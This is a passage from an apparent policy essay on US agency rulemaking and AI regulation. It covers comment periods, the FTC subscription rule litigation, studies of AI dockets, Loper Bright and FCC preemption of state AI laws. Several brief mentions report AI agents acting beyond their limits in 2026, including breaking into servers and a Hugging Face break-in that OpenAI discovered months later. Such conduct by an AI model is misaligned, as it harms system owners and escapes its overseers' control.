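Officials who have spent years on a problem are reluctant to change course near the end. Judicial review adds to this reluctance, because a major change may require a second comment period and the agency must give a reasoned reply to every important comment. A sensible agency therefore does its analysis before it publishes. It then spends the comment period defending a finished argument, which an unexpected comment can only damage. A proposal with large economic effects also needs a cost-benefit analysis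 before publication, and the agency may have to redo that analysis if it later changes what it regulates.

The same pressures can weaken a proposal without changing its subject. An agency that worries about lawsuits may ask less of companies from the start.

Almost all of this effort begins with the proposal. An advance notice may be a few pages of questions, with no draft text, cost estimate or position to defend. If sunk effort explains lock-in, an agency that has published only an advance notice should still be able to change its mind easily. It is then hard to attribute a framing that survives into the final rule to the advance notice, unless the responses determined what staff studied over the following years.

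### The psychology of commitment

Officials might also commit themselves mentally before they have spent much. Seidenfeld (2002), in *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, applied research on accountability to this problem. According to that research, having to explain a decision improves it only under four conditions, which Issacharoff (2002), in *Behavioral Decision Theory in the Court of Public Law*, quotes. The person deciding must:

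1. know about the duty to explain before making any irrevocable commitment;
2. regard the audience as legitimate;
3. not know who the audience will be;
4. expect the audience to judge the process and not the outcome.

Judicial review meets these conditions fairly well. Officials know from the start that someone may sue, they often can't predict which judges will hear the case, and judges mostly examine the agency's reasoning. Public comment meets them less well. Officials know in advance that they must answer comments, but they learn what the comments say only after they have chosen a proposal. They also know most of the regular commenters, many of whom care mainly about the outcome. Asking for comments earlier would help with the timing but would not change who replies.

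Two other legal scholars, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Cynthia Farina, found a further benefit in strict judicial review. It forces an agency to consider alternatives, which psychologists regard as one of the better remedies for overconfidence. So fear of a lawsuit may make officials defensive during the comment period but also more careful during drafting.

Issacharoff doubted that findings about individuals carry over to agencies. He accepted that experts tend to overestimate what they know, see every problem through their own specialty and fall into routine thinking. But most of the experiments tested individuals in laboratories, and very few examined complex institutions. An institution may correct its members' errors. Bridges rarely fall because the people who set their standards build in spare capacity. He also thought that agencies' failures tend to favor powerful interest groups, a pattern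 that ordinary mental error would not produce on its own.

Cognitive lock-in before an agency proposes a rule is therefore plausible but poorly documented. Better evidence would be internal drafts in which officials keep sorting new information under their original questions, and similar cases in which different questions led officials to different results.

### The case for asking early

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski want agencies to do much more early consultation. In their account, officials are most open-minded when they are setting priorities, because they know the least then. In early drafting they are still gathering information and may not have decided whether to act. Later they choose among a few alternatives and write the text. Someone who points out a new problem at the beginning, or describes the existing one differently, can change the whole project. After publication, the agency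 would have to abandon years of work to act on the same comment.

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski interviewed dozens of officials for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure. They found that many agencies already consulted the public early, through advisory committees, focus groups, listening sessions, hotlines and advance notices. But the consultation was not very systematic, and agencies mostly heard from people who volunteered. This kind of consultation could reproduce the imbalance that Wagner's team found.

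More deliberate outreach can bring in other people. Researchers at Cornell University ran a project called Regulation Room with the Department of Transportation and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They summarized proposed rules in plain language, sought out people who seldom comment and moderated an online discussion. Truck drivers, small trucking companies and travelers with disabilities gave the agencies useful information from their own experience. The project shows that an agency can affect who replies, but it worked with published proposals, so it doesn't show that earlier consultation works better. For an AI rule, an agency might seek out nurses who use diagnostic software or contractors who test models for developers.

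The optimists and the pessimists agree that officials become less open as their work proceeds. If they are right, whether an early notice widens or narrows a framing will depend heavily on what the agency asks and who answers.

### Two requests about AI

In 2023, NTIA published 34 questions about AI accountability in the Federal Register. The White House science office published six questions in September 2025 and received 793 comments. Both asked about "barriers", but in nearly opposite senses. NTIA asked what makes it hard to hold AI companies accountable, such as trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements or the lack of a federal privacy law, while the science office asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment and adoption of AI.

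The requests differ on all four parts of a framing:

| | NTIA, April 2023 | White House science office, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI and other automated systems | Federal statutes, rules, guidance and procedures |
| Responsible party | Left open along the supply chain, from developers to customers | Congress and federal agencies |
| Harm | Discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, unsafe or ineffective systems | Delay or loss of useful AI |
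| Measure | Audits, assessments and certifications | Specific legal provisions and the AI uses they hold back |

NTIA's request was the more open of the two. NTIA asked whether accountability measures might unduly burden innovation, whether they could deal with "emergent risks", and what role government policy should have, "if any". It also invited comments on questions it had not asked. Still, it organized most of the request around audits and similar checks. A commenter could have proposed that developers seal off models during testing, but none of the 34 questions covered that subject.

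The science office asked for narrower evidence. Respondents were to identify a particular rule, with a legal citation, and describe the AI application that changing it would allow. The office did not ask about injuries caused by AI, or about rules that were missing or too weak. It acknowledged that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits, and asked how to modify incompatible rules "while preserving regulatory objectives". A respondent could therefore defend a rule's purpose, but had no obvious place to argue for a stricter rule.

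Suppose a hospital discovers that its diagnostic software misses more tumors after an update. NTIA asked when and how often audits should take place, so the hospital could answer directly from its experience. The science office listed approval systems meant for unchanging products among the assumptions that can hold AI back. A software company that had waited months for permission to release an update would have the evidence the office wanted. The hospital could reply that the same approval systems fail to catch faults in later updates, but it would first have to turn a question about what holds AI back into one about what approval systems miss.

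Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, show that a response can adopt the office's categories and still go beyond its questions. They wrote for a research organization that receives some of its funding from companies. They used the office's term "regulatory mismatch" as a heading for examples such as a car safety standard that requires a foot-operated brake and aviation rules that require a pilot to hold a medical certificate. The office had asked about federal barriers, but they also urged Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models. Their organization had also answered NTIA's request in 2023, so the change of questions did not stop it from taking part in both consultations.

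Fruits and colleagues also use a version of the lock-in argument, warning that early, rigid rules can persist long after they become obsolete. They recommend waiting for evidence so that an agency can still write a better rule later. Their model is commercial spaceflight, where a 2004 law let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continue to license launches and investigate accidents but for years barred it from issuing safety rules unless a serious incident occurred. Waiting works best when the regulator can see what happens in the meantime. The FAA oversaw every launch, whereas OpenAI took months to discover some of what its own agents had done in 2026.

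Politics explains the contrast between the two requests better than procedure does. NTIA linked its work to the Biden administration's agenda on racial equity. The science office was following the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed it to ask about regulations that hinder AI. The two offices have different jobs, so the contrast does not show that one agency changed its position. Even so, the questions of 2023 did not prevent the government from asking very different ones two and a half years later. NTIA had planned only a report, and no office had to withdraw a rule or satisfy a court before the framing changed.

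### When the law requires an early step

The FTC cannot skip the advance notice when it makes rules against unfair or deceptive practices under section 18 of its statute. It used one in 2022 to ask about commercial surveillance. Section 18 and a related provision require the commission to:

1. publish an advance notice that describes the "area of inquiry", its objectives and the alternatives it is considering;
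2. propose the exact text of a rule, and only if it has reason to believe that the practices are prevalent;
3. publish a preliminary analysis of the costs and benefits of the proposal and its alternatives, unless the rule is an amendment with an annual economic effect below $100 million;
4. offer an informal hearing as well as a chance to comment in writing;
5. publish a final analysis with the final rule.

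The FTC's attempt to make subscriptions easier to cancel shows how much can depend on these steps. Its original rule, from 1973, covered only plans like book-of-the-month clubs, in which a company announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. In October 2019 the FTC asked in an advance notice whether the rule was still adequate, and described three arrangements it didn't cover: continuing deliveries such as bottled water, automatic renewals, and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The FTC received only 17 comments.

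The FTC proposed a much broader rule in April 2023, covering all "negative option" marketing, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent. The final rule, published in November 2024 after a 3–2 vote, required companies to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. The 1973 description of the problem did not stop the commission from regulating a far larger part of the economy.

Melissa Holyoak, one of the dissenting commissioners, objected that the rule was much broader than the "area of inquiry" in the advance notice. If a court accepted that argument, an FTC advance notice, unlike other agencies' advance notices, would limit the final rule. An FTC notice on false answers by chatbots might then prevent the commission from regulating AI agents, even if it properly proposed to do so. The Eighth Circuit did not decide this question because it found a different fault.

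The commission had predicted that its changes would cost less than $100 million a year, so it published no preliminary analysis. At the hearing, an administrative law judge compared this prediction with the FTC's own estimate that 106,000 businesses offered such plans, which put the $100 million threshold at about $940 per business. She found that, at the lowest hourly rates, costs would exceed the threshold unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, which she considered clearly unrealistic. The commission accepted her finding and published a final analysis, but it never prepared the preliminary one.

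In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit vacated the whole rule in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC argued that omitting the analysis was harmless, since its lowest estimate of the rule's benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The court disagreed because businesses had lost a chance to argue for alternatives, and hearing from them earlier "may well have impacted" the commission's view of how far the rule should reach. It also noted that the commission could have republished its proposal with the missing analysis.

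The court relied partly on a Fifth Circuit decision from earlier in 2025 about a rule against deceptive sales tactics by car dealers. The FTC had omitted the advance notice because it believed another statute allowed a shorter procedure. The Fifth Circuit vacated that rule too, even though the dealers had used every later opportunity to take part. Both courts thought an argument might have more effect if officials hear it early. The decisions don't prove this, because the challengers only had to show that the missing step might have made a difference.

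The FTC started over eight months after losing the subscription case. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the new advance notice contains no draft rule, and that the commission asked whether it needs a new rule or could rely on consumer education, guidance and existing law. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the notice covers many of the same issues as the rule the court had vacated. By then there was a new president, and Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the 2024 rule, had become chairman. The commission stayed interested in the subject despite the court loss and the change in leadership, probably because subscription traps still annoy many people rather than because of lock-in.

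The 1973 framing is a better example. The court's decision restored the old rule, which covered only plans like book-of-the-month clubs, although the FTC had concluded years earlier that the rule did not cover most modern subscriptions. In March 2026, almost six and a half years after its first advance notice, the commission was again asking preliminary questions.

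## What enters the comment record and when it closes

Once an agency publishes a proposal, courts supervise how it handles public comments. The comments become part of the rulemaking record, and a court can strike down the whole rule if the agency leaves an important one unanswered. Comments are also the main legal way to tell an agency about an unfamiliar risk after it has chosen a framing. According to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, the procedure was originally meant to let agencies learn about the unintended consequences of their proposals.

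### The duty to respond

The APA requires an agency to consider comments but doesn't mention replying to them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that courts added the requirement to reply as part of what they expect from a reasoned decision. In a 1977 food case, the Second Circuit objected to an agency leaving "vital questions" from the comments completely unanswered. The Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), where it said agencies have a procedural duty to answer significant comments as well as consider them.

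The Court said this in passing, in an opinion that abolished another judge-made procedure. Critics of the logical outgrowth test could make the same complaint about the duty to respond. But four of the Court's conservative justices have since relied on the duty, so it is probably secure.

Agencies only have to reply to significant comments. Courts usually ask whether a comment is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long filing. Judges sometimes disagree about which comments are significant. A conservancy warned the Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from donating rights over their land. The Eleventh Circuit found the Treasury's reply too cursory, while the Sixth Circuit thought the same comment was too vague to need a reply.

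Under the relevance test, courts largely accept the agency's framing. In a 1992 case about inactive mines, the Ninth Circuit excused EPA from answering comments about how few such mines there were, because EPA's rule depended on whether their discharges were likely to be contaminated. By the same reasoning, if the invented chatbot agency's proposal concerns false answers, the agency has a good argument that a letter about AI agents breaking into servers is irrelevant, however well documented the break-ins are. In 2023 it could also have called the letter speculative.

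A commenter is more likely to get an answer by presenting a different framing as another way to achieve the agency's own goal. *Responding to Alternatives* (Deacon 2024) treats the obligation to respond to alternatives as part of an agency's general duty to explain its choice among the options the law allows. The agency can still reject the alternative in a well-reasoned paragraph.

Levin considers the duty fairly efficient because the people with the most at stake tell the agency which issues matter. He quotes a letter from the American Bar Association's administrative law section that calls rulemaking "to a large extent self-regulating" for this reason. This is a good answer to the lock-in argument when someone outside the agency knows about the problem and has a reason to raise it before the deadline.

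### Hard look review

Judges also examine the agency's reasoning as a whole. Lawyers call this hard look review, and its leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The federal car safety regulator had required new cars to protect their occupants automatically, with airbags or with seat belts that needed no buckling. It then withdrew the requirement, partly because drivers could detach the automatic belts and leave them off. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal, and that if the belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags.

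In that case, hard look review worked against lock-in, because the Court made the agency reconsider an option it had stopped thinking about. But airbags were already part of the agency's standard. Judges are much less likely to fault an agency for overlooking an idea nobody had raised with it.

Hard look review also makes agencies write more. The APA requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, report that these statements have grown much longer because court doctrines encourage agencies to include all their reasons in them. Officials who change a framing late must therefore rewrite a long justification as well as the rule itself, which is a form of practical lock-in.

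### How strict review can be

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows what can happen when a rule's factual basis changes. EPA had issued a single federal plan for 23 states whose own plans did too little to reduce ozone pollution drifting into neighboring states. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA chose the measures that would most cost-effectively improve the air downwind, assuming that all the states would take part. It also provided that the plan would apply unchanged to the remaining states if any dropped out.

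Many states did drop out after lawsuits over EPA's rejection of their own plans, so the federal plan covered only about half of the 23. Industry argued that the measures might no longer be cost-effective. According to the environmental law blog Legal Planet, EPA replied that the record had already closed and that it did not have to update its analysis unless someone asked it to reconsider.

The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for the challengers. Justice Gorsuch accepted that EPA might have had an explanation for why the number of states made no difference, but wrote that "it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan*, 2024). Justice Barrett, dissenting, found only one comment that had raised the objection, and she considered that comment ambiguous at best. She concluded that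 the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan" (quoted in Howe, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*, 2024).

An AI agency could face a similar problem if it set testing requirements on the assumption that all large developers would share the cost of common test facilities, and a court then exempted half of them. One ambiguous letter questioning the assumption might be enough to stop the rule. A cautious agency would examine its assumptions more carefully, which should improve the rule, and avoid changing them late.

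*Ohio* does not settle how an agency must treat evidence that appears after comments close. The majority believed that commenters had raised the problem in time. It was also ruling on an emergency request, so it decided only that the challengers would probably win.

### After the comments close

Months can pass between the end of the comment period and the agency's decision. If evidence of a new risk appears in those months, there is no settled procedure for adding it to the record on which a court will judge the rule.

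The duty to respond, as the Supreme Court worded it in *Mortgage Bankers*, covers only comments that arrive during the comment period. An agency can read a late letter, but if its final rule relies on important new data, it may lose in court for not disclosing that data earlier. Courts have required agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposed rule since a 1973 case about cement plants, and the pipeline regulator lost in 2023 for a similar failure. If the agency ignores the new evidence, a challenger can argue under *State Farm* that it missed an important aspect of the problem. The agency would reply, as EPA did, that the record had closed.

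The safe course is for the agency to reopen the docket, the official file for the rulemaking, and ask for comments on the new evidence. EPA did roughly this in 1999 when an engine maker announced a cleaner design. But reopening takes months and brings in new objections as well as new evidence, and the agency must answer every significant objection.

The incidents of 2026 show that evidence about AI can easily emerge too late for the comment record. If an agency had taken comments on a rule about AI agents from 1 May to 30 June 2026, the docket would have been open when most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI later listed happened. But OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face break-in until 21 July, and it did not discover or disclose many of the other incidents until months after they happened. Outsiders could not have commented on these incidents before the deadline, and neither could OpenAI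 on some of them, because it had not yet discovered them. If the agency had planned to issue its final rule in December, its staff could have learned during the autumn about failures that no comment had mentioned.

Evidence that emerges after the agency issues the final rule generally cannot help either side in court. Someone who wants the agency to act on it can petition for a new rulemaking, but the agency may refuse.

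### Who supplies evidence about AI

Wendy Wagner's 2010 theory of information capture holds that well-funded participants gain an advantage by filling the comment record with so much technical information that others struggle to keep up. AI rulemaking seems especially vulnerable to this because developers know the most about their own systems.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea by counting the sources that commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, including both requests for information and proposed rules. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

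These dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and supplementary attachments. This left 2,664 comments.

They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a check against hand-annotated documents, about four in five of the citations it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. More than half were websites, a category that ranges from news stories to companies' technical reports.

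Businesses submitted more comments than any other group but cited relatively little. The table shows how many citations Tran and colleagues expect in a comment from each type of commenter, relative to a business comment of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 |
| Government | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
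| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

A business comment of typical length would have about four citations, and a university comment of the same length would have nearly ten. Universities stood out mostly for citing research. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law and government material than the businesses did.

Of the citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the commenter cited them. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the cited preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. This is mildly encouraging, because commenters do not wait for journals before telling agencies about new research, though they still can't cite research that comes out after the deadline.

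More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They place any risk with a small set of organizations that keep introducing their own evidence, not with industry as a whole.

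This is useful evidence against the simple view that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, but it leaves much of Wagner's theory untested. Her concern is volume, and the ratios compare comments of equal length, so they don't capture the difference between a company that writes 80 pages and a charity that writes ten. If a developer describes its own unpublished test results without a citation, the study would apparently count that as no evidence. The researchers also left out attachments that included technical appendices. One of their statistical models lists 26 dockets instead of 40, so the comments may come from fewer dockets than reported.

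Tran and colleagues also qualify their conclusion with the word "alone." A count of citations in public comments cannot detect private contacts before a proposal, where Wagner, Barnes and Peters found industry's greatest advantage. Most importantly, Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied but not its effect on any rule, which they could not have measured because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

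*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about Wagner's theory, using a collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies on all subjects. The researchers classified each claim by its main concern. For industry, 63% of claims were about costs and other economic effects, and for law firms, 67% were about legal questions. Agencies have to address both subjects, so the researchers saw this as confirmation of information capture. Individuals' concerns were much more scattered.

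The two findings are compatible, because a company can concentrate on the arguments an agency must answer while citing very few sources for them. To show capture, someone would also have to trace these arguments into the rules.

### Do comments change rules?

Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' description of his 2026 study, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court while keeping control of the policy.

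Some commenters seem to be preparing for the same lawsuit. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organized groups "packing the record" with huge submissions on five energy and environmental proposals. They argue that courts encourage this, because judges generally fault agencies for ignoring technical arguments but rarely for ignoring what residents say about life in their communities.

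By Love's figure, about a third of citations did come with a change, and other researchers have found similar or higher rates. In *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Shapiro examined 12 rules that each had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made changes on 42% of the 708 issues that commenters raised. They agreed to 54% of requests for clearer language and 38% of requests for substantive changes, but accepted only 14% of legal objections. The rate did not depend on whether one commenter or several had raised an issue.

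Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Where they could match a comment to a provision the agency had added to the final rule, the provision used the commenter's wording in 26% of cases. For provisions the agency had modified, the figure was 11%.

Similar wording does not prove that the comment caused the change. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke EPA rules down into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and compared the proposed and final versions. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against about 52% of the others. Within any one rulemaking, however, the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding, and most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. EPA evidently made many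 changes for other reasons, which might include new data, White House review or reconsideration within the agency.

Comments probably change rules fairly often. Shapiro's 38% figure for substantive requests is hard to reconcile with the view that the comment period is a mere formality.

### Framings or details

These studies do not separate a change of framing from a change of detail. If commenters persuaded the hypothetical lending agency to make software developers responsible instead of lenders, Love would record a change in the text, just as he would if the agency gave lenders another month to comply. Shapiro would record one substantive request granted in either case. Spangher and colleagues would see new provisions replace old ones. They did not study agencies' explanations, so they would see no change if an agency kept a testing requirement but changed the harm the test was meant to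 prevent.

Even the simpler task of telling edits from substantive changes is hard to automate. When Fan and Yao checked their results by hand, they found that text-similarity software could not reliably distinguish a rewording from a change in what a company must do.

Shapiro offers two possible explanations for his results that would make the 42% much weaker evidence about framings. Agencies may propose more than they want so that they can give some of it up when people complain. They may also look for requests that don't affect the core of the rule and grant those. Shapiro also raises the more favorable possibility that the process works best when politicians are watching.

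The closest thing to a direct test is *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which traces one framing of harm, that pollution and other burdens fall unfairly on poor and minority communities, through a random sample of 182 rulemakings. The most telling cases are those in which the draft did not mention environmental justice but the final policy addressed it after activists raised it. Pressure from activists changed how some policies dealt with it but had no effect on others. Agencies rarely addressed it in a way that activists found acceptable, and local community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the substantive changes they wanted.

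So a new framing of harm can enter a rule through the comment period, at least when an organized movement spends years pressing for it. Researchers could test AI rules the same way, by looking for proposals that do not mention agents, comments that do, and final rules that respond to those comments. So far, too few AI dockets have produced a final rule to make that comparison.

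## Agency interpretation of old statutes after Chevron

An agency can act on a comment only if its statute allows it to. Most of the statutes that agencies could apply to AI are decades old, and Congress wrote them with telephones, medical devices or dishonest advertising in mind. For 40 years, agencies often decided whether the words of such statutes covered a new kind of system, and they could change their interpretations. Since June 2024, judges have made the final decision, which an agency can't easily change.

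### How Chevron let agencies change their readings

In the 1984 case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court upheld EPA's revised interpretation of a term in the Clean Air Act. The Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with dirty air. EPA had earlier read the term more narrowly, but in 1981 it let states treat an entire plant as one source, so a factory could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. The Court wrote that an agency's initial interpretation is "not instantly carved in stone".

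The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts applied *Chevron* in two steps. The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. An ambiguous word could therefore have several lawful readings, and an agency could switch between them if it explained why.

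*Brand X* (2005) extended this freedom to words that a court had already interpreted. The Communications Act separates telecommunications services, which carry a user's information unchanged, from information services, which let people generate, store or retrieve information. Title II of the Act puts strict duties on telecommunications services, while Title I, which covers information services, contains very few. In 2000 the Ninth Circuit held that cable internet access was at least partly a telecommunications service. Two years later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified it as an information service.

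The Supreme Court sided with the FCC. It held that a court's earlier reading would bind an agency only if that court had found the statute unambiguous. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the rule let executive officials overrule judges.

### The single best reading

In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a federal requirement that some boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch, which the statute did not clearly allow. Two appeals courts had upheld the requirement. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, relying on the APA's instruction that a reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find a statute's single best meaning, which is fixed when Congress enacts it.

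Agencies can still try to persuade courts to accept their reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and how well the view fits what the agency has said before and since. *Loper Bright* added that respect is "especially warranted" for a reading that dates from about the time of the statute, and it also favored readings that had stayed consistent.

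The Court left in place earlier holdings under *Chevron* that particular agency actions were lawful. A challenger needs a better reason for overruling one than the court's reliance on *Chevron*. Two months after *Loper Bright*, in *Tennessee v. Becerra*, the Sixth Circuit followed a 1991 Supreme Court decision on family-planning grants that had rested on *Chevron* deference.

### How a reading could become locked in

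Suppose the statute behind the hypothetical lending rule covers anyone who "takes part in" a credit decision. In 2027 the agency decides that lenders take part and software developers do not. A consumer group sues, and an appeals court holds that the agency's reading is the best one. By 2031 developers are selling systems that approve loans without review by anyone at the bank. Under *Brand X*, the agency could have written a new rule that made developers responsible if the court had found the statute ambiguous. Now it would have to get the court's decision overruled or ask Congress to amend the statute.

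The agency's one other argument would be that a statute with a fixed meaning can still apply to things that did not exist when Congress wrote it. A ruling about developers who sold scoring software need not cover developers whose systems make the whole decision. How much this argument would help the agency depends on how broadly the first court wrote its opinion.

*Skidmore* could lock in a reading without any earlier court decision, because an agency that changes its position loses some of its power to persuade courts. This effect is limited for AI because courts give the most respect to readings issued around the time a statute was enacted. Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934 and last overhauled it in 1996, so no reading that deals with chatbots can date from either time. An interpretation issued in 2027 could gain weight only if the agency kept it unchanged for years.

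Under a new AI statute, by contrast, the agency's first definitions would carry extra weight, even though the agency would have written them when it knew least about how the statute worked in practice.

### The broadband reversals

The dispute in *Brand X* lasted another 20 years, mainly because of net neutrality, the policy that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. Commissions with Democratic majorities wanted to impose it using their Title II powers, which cover only telecommunications services. Republican commissions preferred the lighter treatment of information services. The main decisions, most of which Spiwak recounts in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, were these:

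| FCC decision | Classification | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable internet) | Upheld by the Supreme Court, 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Struck down by the Sixth Circuit, January 2025 |

Under *Chevron*, courts upheld both of the FCC's classifications of broadband. The Sixth Circuit had to choose one in *In re MCP No. 185*. It held that broadband providers offer an information service because they give customers the ability to retrieve information from elsewhere, and it said that *Loper Bright* allowed it to end the FCC's vacillation.

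This is legal lock-in, but the case is weak evidence that the flexibility agencies lost was valuable. *Chevron* let the FCC revise its interpretation as it learned more, but the commission's reversals followed changes of party in the White House much more closely than changes in the technology.

The court enforced a distinction that Congress drew in 1996, not an agency's early mistake. At that time, most people who used the internet at home dialed in over a telephone line. If the distinction fits modern broadband badly, the problem comes more from the statute than from rulemaking.

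A future commission could still try again. A lottery among several appeals courts sent the case to the Sixth Circuit, and a different circuit could read the statute differently. But the commission would have to convince that court that its reading was the best one, even though the agency had argued for the opposite reading in 2002 and 2018.

### Can the FCC override state AI laws?

These old categories now matter for AI. The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws, and federal law can preempt, or override, a conflicting state law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI regulation interferes with the commission's duties under the Communications Act.

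The FCC took up the idea on 30 September 2025 in two documents about building communications networks. One was a notice of inquiry on wireline networks, much of it about local permits and fees. The FCC also asked there whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications services. In the other, a proposed rule on wireless networks, the FCC asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt such laws under two sections of the Act, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025).

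To use those sections, the FCC has to describe state AI laws as obstacles to telephone and internet networks. Under that framing, a state law on deepfakes or rent-setting software matters only if it obstructs a network. The commission chose the framing because its statute is about communications, not because of what it knew about AI.

**The case for preemption.** Section 253 bars state laws that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and requires the FCC to preempt them. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for network companies, urged the commission to use this power wherever state AI laws "effectively prohibit covered services". Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that operators use AI to manage traffic, find faults and serve customers. He argued that differing state laws could limit these tools and slow construction,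 and asked the FCC to preempt sweeping laws such as Colorado's 2024 law.

Some court opinions also support this side. The Eighth Circuit held in 2018 that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. If AI products are information services, that reasoning could displace many state laws. Judge Stephen Williams of the D.C. Circuit argued in a 2019 dissent that it made no sense for the FCC to be able to protect strict federal rules from state interference but not a decision to regulate lightly.

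In their *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republican-led Utah and Tennessee, replied that AI is an information service and therefore outside section 253. They argued that a chatbot generates and processes information, whereas telecommunications carries a user's information unchanged. They cited the Sixth Circuit's broadband opinion, which noted that everyone agrees websites such as search engines and online shops provide information services. They also relied on *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

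The states also complained that the FCC had never defined AI. If it could preempt state oversight of everything that uses AI, they argued, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) quotes Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge as saying the question was not "even a close call".

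*Mozilla*, which came out of the broadband reversals, is the states' best authority. In 2018 the FCC classified broadband as an information service and said states could not impose the rules it was repealing. The D.C. Circuit accepted the classification but rejected the ban on state rules, reasoning that the commission had given up the authority it needed to preempt them when it took broadband out of Title II. The Ninth Circuit later used similar reasoning to let California enforce its net neutrality law, and the Second Circuit did the same for a New York law that requires providers to offer low-income households broadband for $15 or $20 a month, depending on speed.

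The opponents have the better argument. Spiwak, who heads a research center on telecommunications policy, wants a single national framework for AI, with Congress overriding state laws. But he thinks the FCC is "highly unlikely" to succeed, because section 253 concerns barriers to entering telecommunications and AI is a general-purpose technology. The Eighth Circuit's approach also looks vulnerable. When the Supreme Court declined to review that case in 2019, Justices Thomas and Gorsuch doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating counts as law that can displace state law.

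Courts might uphold a much narrower FCC order. Section 253 would plausibly apply if a state banned the software that a telephone company needs to route calls. But such an order would leave almost every state law on chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software untouched.

*Loper Bright* makes a broad FCC order harder to defend, but it isn't the main obstacle. The FCC lost on preemption in *Mozilla* five years before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Even if the commission could reinterpret the statute again and return broadband to Title II, it would gain power over internet providers, not chatbot makers.

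### The position in December 2026

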